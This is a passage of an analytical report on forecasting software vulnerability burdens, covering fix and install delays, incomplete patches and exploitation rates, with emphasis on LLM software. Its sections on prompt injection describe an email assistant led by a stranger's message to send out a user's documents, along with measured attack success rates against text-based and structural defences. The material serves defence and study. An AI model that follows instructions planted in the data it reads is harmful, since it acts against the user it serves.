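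In 2026, for example, the first month of new data was more useful than the older pattern for predicting the next three months. A forecast in early February that every month would repeat January's 4,283 records would have had an average error of 18% for February to April, against 33% for the monthly predictions that add up to 43,757. The comparison covers only three months, and it is slightly unfair because the model behind the monthly predictions was apparently trained only on data to the end of 2025.

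Backtests must predict as far ahead as the real forecast. The model that Gamblin retrained in May, using daily data from January 2020 to April 2026, predicted 5,784 records for October, but the actual number was almost three times as high. Testing it only one month ahead would have given an analyst little warning of such a large error at six months.

The past errors used to set a forecast interval must include years when the process changed. The forecast's 7.48% error in 2025 came from a period of fairly regular growth, so using it to set the interval for 2026 would have made that interval much too narrow.

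The longer forecasts need refitting as well. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the February medians were 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. For the 2027 figure to hold, the number of records would now have to fall by more than half in a year.

### Whether the surge will pass

Talos expects the surge to level off. Its researchers argue, in Hinton's account, that AI models are finding familiar kinds of flaws in decades of old code and haven't discovered a new class. Reports should decline once the models have worked through the backlog and developers use them to check new code before release. Talos cites the precedent of format string flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as formatting instructions. Researchers recognised these as a class in 2000, and reports rose until 2005 and then fell.

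The precedent is weak because it concerns a single type of mistake, while the 2026 increase covers every class of vulnerability. A better model can also find flaws that an earlier AI search missed. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model then found 271 old bugs fixed in Firefox 150. The two searches may have differed in effort and in what they counted, but they show that a first search can miss many flaws.

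The main disagreement is about how many flaws exist. The security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguished between sparse vulnerabilities, where each fix noticeably reduces the number left, and plentiful ones, where it hardly does. Lbath and colleagues point out that forecasts of an end to the surge assume vulnerabilities are sparse. They found no sign of exhaustion so far in the code they could date. This is only limited evidence against Talos, because reports would also keep rising early in a search that eventually ran out of flaws.

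Greig reports that Google's analysts expect AI-assisted discovery to keep growing in the short to medium term. It could still peak later, so this forecast doesn't settle the question either.

Lbath and colleagues also constructed a scenario in which the surge ends. Between July 2025 and September 2026, records crediting an LLM-based system multiplied at an annual rate of about 8.8, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 14.8. In the scenario, this growth slows until the number of records peaks, and the number then halves every 10 to 24 months. The date of the peak is based on what three practitioners expect, so the scenario isn't evidence that a peak is coming. A year after the peak, AI-driven reports would still be at 44% to 71% of their highest level, so even this optimistic scenario doesn't imply a quick return to the numbers of early 2025.

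One way to test the two views is to see how often independent teams find the same flaws. If two teams search the same code, a rough estimate of the total is:

total flaws = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both

If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 flaws appear in both sets, the estimated total is 100. If only 2 appear in both, it is 1,000. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and it includes only flaws that their tools can find. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. Systematic records of such duplicate reports could be used to estimate the total, though a single case can't.

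### Why old code says little about LLM features

Even if Talos is right about old code, flaws in LLM features could keep increasing, because developers are still adding such features.

Suppose that old code contains 10,000 latent flaws and gains no new ones. LLM features start with 100 and gain 20 a month. People report 5% of the latent flaws in each group every month:

| Month | Reports in old code | Reports in LLM features |
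|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 |
| 12 | 284 | 11 |
| 24 | 154 | 15 |
| 36 | 83 | 18 |

Total reports fall by about 80% over three years, while reports in LLM features more than triple. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the problem was going away.

AI review before release could reduce the 20 new flaws a month. It should work best on conventional mistakes such as poor input checking. It may help less with design flaws like the one in Alice's email assistant, because even if a reviewer spots the danger, removing it could mean removing a function the company wants to sell.

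### Making the correction

The corrections can go into one model, with a separate monthly series for each issuer:

ln(expected records) = issuer's usual level + b × ln(effort) + step + slope × months since the break

Effort is a covariate, as in the Juice Shop experiment, and the constant b shows how strongly the number of records responds to it. If b is 1, doubling the effort doubles the records. If b is below 1, each extra unit of effort produces fewer records than the last. Among records that name a finder, 2.6 times as many finders produced 2.1 times as many records in 2026, which gives b = ln(2.1) / ln(2.6) ≈ 0.78. This is only a rough illustration, because new finders may work fewer hours than established ones and people who search without success never appear in the credits. Hours worked, money spent on AI searches, or the total number of reports submitted to a bug bounty would be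 better measures, where organisations publish them.

The series should include the same issuers throughout, and any that changed their procedures should be grouped separately. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down records since 2020 by issuer, which saves some of this work. Dating each flaw by its first public disclosure keeps old advisories with new CVE numbers out of the current year.

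An issuer's records of conventional flaws can serve as a control for its records of flaws in LLM features. If its recorded conventional flaws triple while its recorded LLM-feature flaws quadruple, the latter have grown by a factor of 4/3, or 33%, relative to the control. The analyst would attribute only that 33% to growth in the actual number of flaws in LLM features. This comparison assumes that search effort and recording rose equally in both groups. If AI searches concentrated on old conventional code, it would underestimate the growth in LLM-feature flaws.

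The step and slope allow for a break in the series, meaning a lasting change in the process that produces the records. The step represents a sudden jump, and the slope represents faster growth afterward. The analyst should date the break from an outside event, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April, because choosing the month that fits best makes the change look more certain than it is. Issuers published 5,660 records in April and 16,949 in October, growth of about 20% a month. At that rate, they would publish about 152,000 in October 2027 alone, so the slope has to fade. If each month's growth in the logarithm of the count is 80% of the previous month's, the monthly count levels off at about 2.1 times October's. If it is 50%, the count levels off at 1.2 times October's. The data can't yet distinguish between these two rates of fading, so the forecast should include both.

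Finally, the analyst should widen the intervals using actual forecast errors, including those from 2026. The yearly forecast missed by about 7% in 2025 and will have been too low by a factor of about 2.1 in 2026 if the year ends at 123,600. Treating these as two draws from a lognormal distribution centred on the forecast gives a 90% interval that extends from the median by a factor of about 2.4 in each direction, instead of 1.98. Allowing for the small sample of two errors raises the factor to about 4.6. With a median of 120,000, the interval then runs from roughly 26,000 to 550,000. To narrow it, the analyst should add evidence, such as backtests on individual issuers, rather than leave out 2026 as an exception.

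## Estimating how fast flaws are fixed and whether the fixes hold

Two delays determine how long a reported flaw counts toward the vulnerability burden. Time to fix is the delay between the flaw being reported and a fix being released, and time to install is the delay between that release and when users install it.

The two delays need separate estimates because different people cause them. A vendor that hires more security engineers can shorten time to fix, but a customer that updates its laptops once a quarter will still install the fix late. The mean total delay is the sum of the two mean delays, but this generally doesn't hold for medians.

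### Flaws that are still open when the data end

Suppose researchers report ten flaws on the same day and an analyst follows them for 90 days. Maintainers fix five of them, on days 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The other five are still open on day 90. The mean time to fix for the five fixed flaws is 21 days, but half of the ten flaws have already been open more than four times as long.

The five open flaws are censored cases, meaning the analyst knows only that each will take more than 90 days to fix. Leaving them out makes maintainers look much faster than they are. Counting them as fixed on day 90 gives a mean of 55.5 days, which is still only a minimum.

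The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses both the fixed and the open flaws. It gives S(t), the share of flaws still open t days after the report:

S(t) = product, over all days up to t with a fix, of (1 − fixed / at risk)

"Fixed" is the number of flaws maintainers fix on that day. "At risk" is the number still open and under observation just before that day.

| Day | At risk | Fixed | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
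| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.50 |

S(t) then stays at 0.50 until day 90, so the median time to fix is at least 40 days. The data do not extend past day 90.

In this example a simple count gives the same answer, because the analyst observed every open flaw for the full 90 days. But real reports arrive on different dates. Suppose researchers had reported two of the five open flaws only 15 days before the data ended. Those two are at risk on days 5 and 10 and then drop out, which leaves six flaws at risk on day 20. The estimate for day 40 becomes 0.80 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.40. A simple count would still give 50% open, because it treats the two recently reported flaws as if they had stayed open for 40 days.

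Greenwood's formula gives the uncertainty:

standard error = S(t) × √(sum of fixed / [at risk × (at risk − fixed)])

On day 40 of the original example, the standard error is 0.50 × √0.10 ≈ 0.16. The 95% interval for the share of flaws still open runs from about 19% to 81%, so ten flaws are far too few for a useful forecast.

The curve also gives the share of open flaws fixed each month, which the forecast needs. Maintainers fixed four of the ten flaws (40%) in the first 30 days, one of the remaining six (17%) in the next 30, and none in the last 30. An analyst with enough data should use separate shares for flaws of different ages, because a single monthly share would not reflect this slowdown.

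The method assumes that maintainers fix flaws that drop out of observation as quickly as those that remain. This is reasonable if flaws drop out only because the data end, but wrong if they drop out because maintainers have abandoned the project. A flaw in an abandoned project has almost no chance of being fixed, so the analyst should treat abandonment as a separate outcome rather than as censoring.

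### Time to fix in LLM software

Data on LLM software are scarce, and most published averages cover only fixed flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers, drawn from the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub, with data to February 2026. Maintainers released a change to address 41 of them, after 37.3 days on average. The other 12 had been open for an average of 92.3 days when the data ended. Maintainers had responded to nine of those without fixing them, and nobody had responded to the other three.

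The 37.3 days has the same weakness as the 21 days in the example. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would require the dates for each flaw, but the averages are enough for a rougher calculation. If maintainers fix a constant share of the open flaws each day, then:

daily fix rate = number of fixes / total days that all flaws were open

The total is 41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3 ≈ 2,637 days, so the rate is 41 / 2,637 ≈ 0.0155 a day. At that rate, the mean time to fix is about 64 days, the median is about 45 days, and about 37% of open flaws are fixed each month. If the rate falls as flaws get older, as in the ten-flaw example, the true mean is longer.

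Even 64 days may be an underestimate, because Shi and colleagues counted from the first public report to the code change that contained the fix. This leaves out any time spent on a private report beforehand and the wait between the code change and a release that users can install.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified 890 flaws in packages used by 52 open-source LLM repositories. For 68.9% of the flaws, a fix was available before public disclosure. For 28%, the fix came afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. The remaining 3.1% had no fix when the data ended. The 25-day median covers only the flaws whose fix came after disclosure.

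These flaws are mostly conventional, and three large projects account for 71% of the 890: TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and two general tools, Django and Ansible. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws at once, so the results depend heavily on one project's release schedule. The results may also overstate how well small projects fix flaws, since the packages with unfixed flaws had a median of 13,079 GitHub stars, against 63,144 for packages with fixed ones.

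Liu and colleagues also applied the Kaplan–Meier method to the period before disclosure. Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. But the data included only flaws that had become public. Flaws that are still latent don't appear even as censored cases, so the method can't correct for them, and the true latent period is probably longer.

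There appears to be no published estimate of how long LLM-in-the-loop flaws alone take to fix. An analyst could start with the MCP rate and widen the range, since many MCP flaws have ordinary fixes, such as checking input before running a command.

### What penetration tests found

A penetration test is an attack that a company commissions on its own systems to find flaws. These tests cover private applications that never appear in CVE records. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests from nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The testing company Cobalt sold the tests, supplied the data and co-published the report, so it has a commercial interest in results that suggest companies need more testing.

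In tests of AI and LLM applications, 32% of findings were high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Companies may commission AI tests mainly for applications that already worry them, so the difference may not apply to the average LLM feature.

Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test. A typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings overall. In the previous year's report, the AI share was 21%. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives 69% for serious findings of all kinds that year. The two AI figures are roughly comparable, because Cobalt (2025) specified in June that the 21% refers to high-severity flaws. The 69% and the 86% are harder to compare, because the first is a share of all serious findings and the second describes a typical organisation.

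The rise from 21% to 38% doesn't prove that companies now fix AI flaws faster. The 2026 data span five years, so the two reports probably include some of the same findings, which had another year to be resolved before the second count. If customers resolve 2% of open AI findings every month, they will have resolved 21.5% after one year and 38.4% after two. Ageing alone could therefore produce almost the entire rise, but it probably explains only part of it because new findings lower the average age. A fair comparison would use the share resolved within a fixed period, such as 90 days after each test.

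In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low AI figure largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. That is plausible for customers that rent their model from a supplier, but the announcement doesn't separate those problems from ordinary mistakes in customers' own code, so the explanation remains untested.

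Cobalt also reports the half-life of high-risk findings, the time until customers have resolved half of them. This is more informative than the average resolution time of resolved findings because it also accounts for open ones. The half-life was 10 days for the best organisations and 249 days for the slowest 10%. Only 38% of AI findings have been resolved, so as a group they have no observed half-life yet. A Kaplan–Meier estimate could provide one if many of the open findings are recent.

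The same research shows why analysts shouldn't rely on what companies say about their own speed. Among 450 people surveyed, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the security staff who do the work agreed.

### How other software compares

The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme, passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. Among fixed flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but the data cover only six weeks and 28 flaws.

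Fixing could have slowed during 2026 without much effect on the medians so far. The medians leave out unfixed flaws, and they are so close to the deadline that they may mainly reflect its length. The sample is also grouped by the date each advisory was released. When reports increase rapidly, the advisories released in one quarter include many quick fixes for recent reports, while the slow fixes for those reports appear in later quarters.

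Chrome has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws. The median time to fix a flaw reported from outside Google was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system with finding the flaw, which may be because those reports contain better evidence or concern simpler mistakes.

For many open-source projects, whether a flaw gets fixed at all is more uncertain than how long the fix takes. The table shows what happened to reports from several programmes. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot find bugs automatically by feeding software unusual inputs. Project Zero is a Google research team, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws. "Curated" means the finder sends fewer, selected reports.

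| Programme | How reports arrive | When counted | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | In the owner's workflow | Within 90 days; 2021 study | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Curated | February 2022, for 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk | Within 90 days; 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 26% |
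| Patch the Planet | In bulk | November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | In bulk | November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of curated reports but only 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues caution that the reporting programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity, validity and age of their reports. Companies judged 72% of 886 closed bug bounty reports from XBOW, an AI system, to be genuine, so some of the reports counted as unfixed never needed a fix.

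The main difficulty for a forecaster is that, except for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, the table gives the share of reports fixed by a certain date, however recent the reports were. At the rate estimated for the MCP flaws, maintainers would fix 25% of reports within 19 days and 5% within about three days. Unless most of Anthropic's reports were that recent, maintainers were fixing them more slowly than MCP flaws. A forecaster would need the age of each report to know whether they were.

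The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures both use a 90-day limit, so they are easier to compare. Both predate AI-assisted searching, which suggests low fix rates for bulk reports aren't specific to AI. A company that searches its own code avoids part of the problem, because the people who receive the findings can also release the fix. Lbath and colleagues describe three vendors that did this and released fixes at many times their earlier rate.

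### Time to install

After a vendor releases a fix, the method of updating largely determines how soon users are safe. For software on users' computers, Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. The last machines take much longer. In companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers.

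Even flaws that attackers are known to use can remain open. The KEV catalogue, kept by the US agency CISA, lists vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 report, which found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025. Verizon's median time for remediation was 43 days. This can't be the median time to full remediation across all cases, since only 26% were fully remediated. It must either leave out the unfinished cases or measure something less demanding, such as the first installation of a patch. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that half of all organisations are safe after 43 days.

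LLM projects face a similar delay when they use a package with a flaw. Liu and colleagues found that projects adopted a fixed version a median of 11 days after its release, though one took 502 days. The median covers only updates that developers made, so it describes the most attentive projects. Just nine of the 52 repositories contained any change that addressed a vulnerability, and 25 of the 33 with a list of dependencies allowed at least one vulnerable version.

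Automated update proposals help, but they don't remove the delay. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and 3% of updates broke the software. An analyst can treat an update that nobody accepts as a censored case, like an unfixed flaw.

Estimates of time to install for an LLM feature should therefore be based on products that update in the same way. An assistant in a browser with automatic updates may get fixes installed about as fast as the browser does, while an MCP server that a developer downloaded once and forgot may never receive the fix.

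### Why some LLM flaws have no complete patch

All these measurements assume that a fix removes the flaw, which is often untrue for prompt injection. By contrast, developers can prevent an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a database treats as part of a command. They send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

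An LLM has no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers can label each part, but the model may still follow an instruction in the wrong one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be. It advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

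The company behind Alice's email assistant could train the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail, which would make Bob's attack succeed less often. It could also require Alice's approval before the assistant sends mail. This would limit the harm even when the model follows Bob's instructions, but Alice would lose some of the automation she wanted, and she might approve a harmful message without reading it closely.

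Shi and colleagues measured how much a text-based defence can lower the success rate of attacks. They wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at known flaws in MCP servers and tested them on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the defence, they added security warnings to the tool descriptions and asked the model to reconsider each tool call, but didn't change the servers' code.

| Defence | Successful attempts |
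|---|---|
| None | 56.61% |
| General warning in the tool description | 21.63% |
| Warning about the tool's specific risks | 6.69% |
| Reconsidering the call, without a warning | 2.19% |
| Specific warning and reconsidering the call | 0.04% |

This is a large improvement, but the flaws are still in the servers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

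chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, a 0.04% success rate would give an attacker about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. At 2.19%, the chance would be 89% in a hundred attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who studies the defence may find wording that works much more often. A low success rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker.

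Designers of structural defences argue that even if a model can't separate instructions from data, the software around it can restrict what the data can influence. In CaMeL, for example, a system that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, one model reads only the user's request and writes a small program of the steps to take. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break its rules.

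With this design, Bob's email could supply a date for a meeting but couldn't add a step that sends Alice's documents to Bob. In the designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the rules, and the design doesn't stop a malicious email from distorting a summary. The design is especially hard to apply to an assistant that must decide what to do based on the content of incoming mail.

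The NCSC is right that developers can't rely on the model to enforce the boundary, but CaMeL shows that other software can enforce part of it, with some loss of usefulness. A forecaster can therefore stop counting a flaw toward the burden if the fix makes the harmful action impossible even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. If the fix only makes the model less likely to follow them, the forecaster should keep counting the flaw but assign it a lower chance of successful attack.

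### How well AI agents repair these flaws

Many LLM-in-the-loop flaws do have complete patches, because developers can restrict what happens to the model's output. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI agents can write such patches for the flaws in their LiLCVE dataset. They combined five repair agents with four models, for a total of 20 configurations. Two of the agents work only on Python projects, so they tried to patch fewer flaws.

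The agent received a description of each flaw but no hints about how to fix it. A patch counted as successful only if the software still built, every security test failed to exploit it, and all tests of normal functions passed. The security tests included variations on the original attack. These tests used fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model, so the experiment measured whether a patch makes dangerous output harmless, not whether it prevents prompt injection.

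On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of LLM-ecosystem flaws. The success rate for conventional flaws was 4.7 percentage points higher than for LLM-ecosystem flaws. The best configuration, the agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws. It fixed 15 of the 20 in which the product runs code written by the model, but only two of the seven that involve the choice or use of tools.

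In a statistical comparison, the odds of repairing an LLM-in-the-loop flaw were 0.58 times those for an LLM-ecosystem flaw (95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). The ratio rose to 0.776 when Ma and colleagues adjusted for all the other factors they considered together, though they give no interval for it. Some of the difference may therefore come from factors such as programming language or severity.

The developers' own patches suggest that LLM-in-the-loop flaws also need larger repairs when people fix them. The median patch changed 43 lines for these flaws and 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws. Cost was a smaller obstacle for the AI agents, since a successful repair of an LLM-in-the-loop flaw cost between $0.07 and $10.11.

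In tests by Ma and colleagues, about 51% of generated patches (339 of 670) passed only the security tests or only the functionality tests. Of these, 219 kept the product working but left the flaw exploitable, and 120 blocked the attack but broke a normal function. Ma and colleagues report the share as 72.3%, but their detailed counts show that this figure covers only the 469 patches from failed attempts and excludes the 201 successful ones.

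The 219 patches are more dangerous because ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Maintainers who accepted every patch that passed the functionality tests would accept roughly 420, and about half of those would leave the flaw exploitable.

One failed patch was for LlamaIndex, a library for connecting LLMs to data. The library ran database queries written by a model, and a malicious query could create files. The AI agent's patch searched queries for forbidden words, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained one. The developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action. Another patch, for the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT, cleaned the model's output in one part of the program, but some messages reached the screen by a different route. The developers' patch cleaned all messages just before display.

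These success rates are already somewhat dated. Lbath and colleagues describe the Defense Factory, a pipeline in which OpenAI and its partners had to withdraw only 0.53% of fixes by September 2026. That figure covers many kinds of flaws, comes from the developer, and includes only patches that passed the pipeline's checks. It shows how much checking can help, but not whether the gap between LLM-in-the-loop flaws and other flaws has narrowed.

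### Incomplete fixes

Some fixes also miss part of a flaw. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, examined a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. The software loaded tools from local files without the operator's permission, which let an attacker run code. The developers added a permission check in two places but missed a third that also loaded these files. Version 4.6.31 blocked the original attack but not the one through the missed route. That route received its own CVE record, and version 4.6.32 closed it.

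Garware tested each route separately with harmless code, because repeating the original attack would have given the wrong answer. Each test also included a permitted action that had to succeed. Otherwise, software that rejected everything because of a broken installation would have looked repaired.

Garware also compared versions before and after fixes for five flaws in three other frameworks. All five attacks worked in the older versions, and none worked in the newer ones. The cases were hand-picked, so one incomplete fix among six is not a reliable estimate of how common incomplete fixes are. A result of "no violation" applies only to the attacks that Garware tried.

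One of the five shows that errors in version data can distort time to fix. The CVE record for a flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, lists no fixed version, and other databases listed any release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe, which was an inference. Garware found that 1.11.0 was still vulnerable and that 1.11.1 blocked the attack. An analyst who relied on the inferred version would have dated the fix too early and told users of 1.11.0 that they were safe.

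To include incomplete fixes in a forecast, an analyst needs a reopening rate:

reopening rate = fixes shown to be incomplete / fixes released

Every fix in the calculation should have the same follow-up period, such as 12 months. Otherwise recent fixes will look more reliable because people have had less time to find problems with them. If follow-up periods differ, the Kaplan–Meier method works here too, with the fix's release as the start and the discovery of a problem as the event. A new CVE record for a route the fix missed should count as a reopening of the old flaw, not a new flaw.

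Shi and colleagues found that four of the 41 MCP flaws with a fix were still exploitable, a reopening rate of 9.8%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 4% and 23%. One incomplete fix was in the Markdownify MCP server, which converts web pages to text. The server could fetch private pages on an internal network, so the developers added a check for private addresses. A user pointed out that the check had inherited known weaknesses from its source project. An older study of 4,080 security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found a similar rate of about 7%.

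A central value of 7 to 10% would be reasonable for LLM software, with the wider range as a sensitivity test. The share of fixes that a company withdraws is not a substitute for this estimate, because companies usually withdraw a fix when it breaks something, and a fix that leaves the flaw exploitable may break nothing.

Suppose maintainers release 40 fixes in a month and the reopening rate is 10%. Once users have installed all the fixes, the burden falls by 36 flaws. The other four flaws return to the latent state until somebody notices them, even though their records list them as fixed.

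The forecast also needs a never-fixed share, the proportion of reported flaws for which no maintainer will ever release a fix. If p is that share, the survival curve has two parts:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × F(t)

Among the flaws that will eventually be fixed, F(t) is the share still open after t days. As F(t) approaches zero, the curve levels off at p. The ten-flaw curve is level at 0.50 from day 40 to day 90, but the data are compatible with any value of p from 0 to 0.50, because the five open flaws could all be fixed in the following year.

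In the MCP data, 12 of 53 flaws had no fix when the data ended, so at most 23% of that sample will never be fixed. Liu and colleagues' 3.1% is also the share without a fix when their data ended, and it comes mostly from large, active projects. An analyst could reasonably try never-fixed shares of 3%, 10% and 20% for LLM software. The choice has little effect over a few months but a large one over several years, because unfixed flaws accumulate. If researchers report 100 flaws a month, a never-fixed share of 3% adds 36 permanent flaws a year, while 20% adds 240.

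## Estimating how many open flaws are attacked

Attackers use only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. Roytman of Empirical Security writes in an article on longform.social that about 48,000 flaws were disclosed in 2025. Of these, fewer than 3,000 had public exploit code, and about 700 showed evidence of exploitation. A forecaster who assumed that attackers use every disclosed flaw would overestimate the number exploited by a factor of about 70.

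### Who counts attacked flaws

The KEV catalogue is the usual source. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and users can take a clear action. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* describes the catalogue as conservative and limited largely to what the US government can see.

Other organisations count exploited flaws differently. Google's figure covers flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts flaws of any age in the year when evidence of exploitation first appears. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for 2025. Q-Feeds' *Evolving threats* (2026), citing Talos, gives 241 KEV additions and 48,196 CVE records for that year, and Greig gives Google's count as 127.

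| Source | Attacked flaws, 2025 | Share of 48,196 records |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | 0.26% |
| KEV catalogue | 241 | 0.50% |
| Empirical Security | About 700 | 1.5% |
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1.8% |

Part of the sevenfold range comes from old flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reports that only 47.7% of its 884 flaws had 2025 CVE numbers. That is about 422 flaws, or 0.9% of the year's records. This share is still more than three times Google's. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in how much evidence each organisation sees and accepts.

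VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable computers, which it calls canaries, to attract attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws on the canaries in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them in its KEV catalogue. The catalogue therefore gives a minimum count of exploited flaws.

All of these sources count flaws, not attacks. For example, the flaw in BeyondTrust's software that Greig describes adds one to each count, even though one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

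### Whether attacks are keeping up with disclosures

Hinton reports that Talos found a 105% rise in CVE records from a year earlier and a 37% rise in KEV additions, so the ratio of additions to records fell by about a third (1.37 / 2.05 = 0.67). Microsoft's monthly updates show a similar gap. Attackers had already exploited three of the 975 flaws in September's update and one of the 1,415 in October's.

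The ratio will probably recover somewhat, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody finds evidence of an attack. More than a third of the exploited flaws in Talos's 2026 data are from 2025 or earlier, so attackers may still exploit many of this year's flaws.

Google's count grew faster, reaching 141 in the first eight months of 2026. That is 17.6 a month, up 67% from 10.6 a month in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's growth as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of both years. CISA had counted just over 67,000 records by late September, so the 141 flaws are at least 0.21% of the records published by August. That is close to the 2025 share, although the 2026 flaws had less time to attract attackers. Google's data therefore give less reason than Talos's to expect attacks to lag far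 behind disclosures.

### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. *CVE Intelligence* (stacyshki, 2026) describes a daily score from 0 to 1 based on details of the CVE record, threat intelligence and observed exploitation.

Severity ratings measure how much damage an attack could do, not how likely one is. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) looked at about 3,700 flaws with a severity of at least 9 out of 10 and found that 95% had an EPSS score below 5%. Of the 32 that scored 50% or more, 25 were in the KEV catalogue.

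That 78% doesn't show how well EPSS predicts attacks, because EPSS uses observed exploitation and a score can rise after the attacks begin. The comparison also starts from flaws with high scores, so it can't show how many attacked flaws had low ones. For a fair test, an analyst would save the scores on one day and check 30 days later which flaws had been attacked. If the scores were accurate, attackers would have used about 20 of every 1,000 flaws that scored about 2%.

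If the scores are well calibrated, their sum is the expected number of attacked flaws in a group. Many low-scoring flaws can add more to that total than a few high-scoring ones. If Talos's 3,500 or so low-scoring flaws averaged 1%, they would add 35 to the total, while 32 flaws averaging 75% would add 24.

An analyst can calculate this sum for the LLM-related records in the broad series. But flaws without CVE records have no scores, and the model learns mostly from attacks that network sensors can detect, which would rarely include a malicious paragraph in an email.

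### Why the 2025 share doesn't transfer to LLM features

Google's figures give a 2025 share of 127 / 48,196 = 0.26%, or 0.25% using the 49,972 records from the forecasting comparison. This is a share of one year's disclosures and doesn't account for how long each flaw was open, so it isn't a monthly rate.

It also averages over very different products. A third of the newly exploited flaws VulnCheck listed in early 2026 were in content management systems, which run websites, and many others were in network equipment. Attackers can reach both directly from the internet. An LLM feature inside an accounting system may be much harder to reach. An exposed agent with stored passwords may be easier and more rewarding to attack.

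Data on AI software suggest that the share of its flaws that are exploited can be above or below the average for all software. Zafran estimates that 1,418 AI-specific CVE records appeared in 2025 and that at least 13 AI-related flaws, or 0.9%, were exploited. Zafran attributes the 13 to CISA's catalogue, but its total of 883 exploited flaws almost matches VulnCheck's list. On that list, the average for all software was 1.8%, about twice the AI figure.

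In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Talos's keyword search found 452 AI-related records in the same period, or 988 with "openclaw" added to the keywords. These counts put the exploited share of AI flaws at 6.2% or 2.8%, compared with 1.4% for all software. The AI shares are rough because the two companies define AI software differently and some of the 28 flaws may be older than 2026. They still suggest that attackers became more interested in AI software.

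### Whether attacks are getting faster

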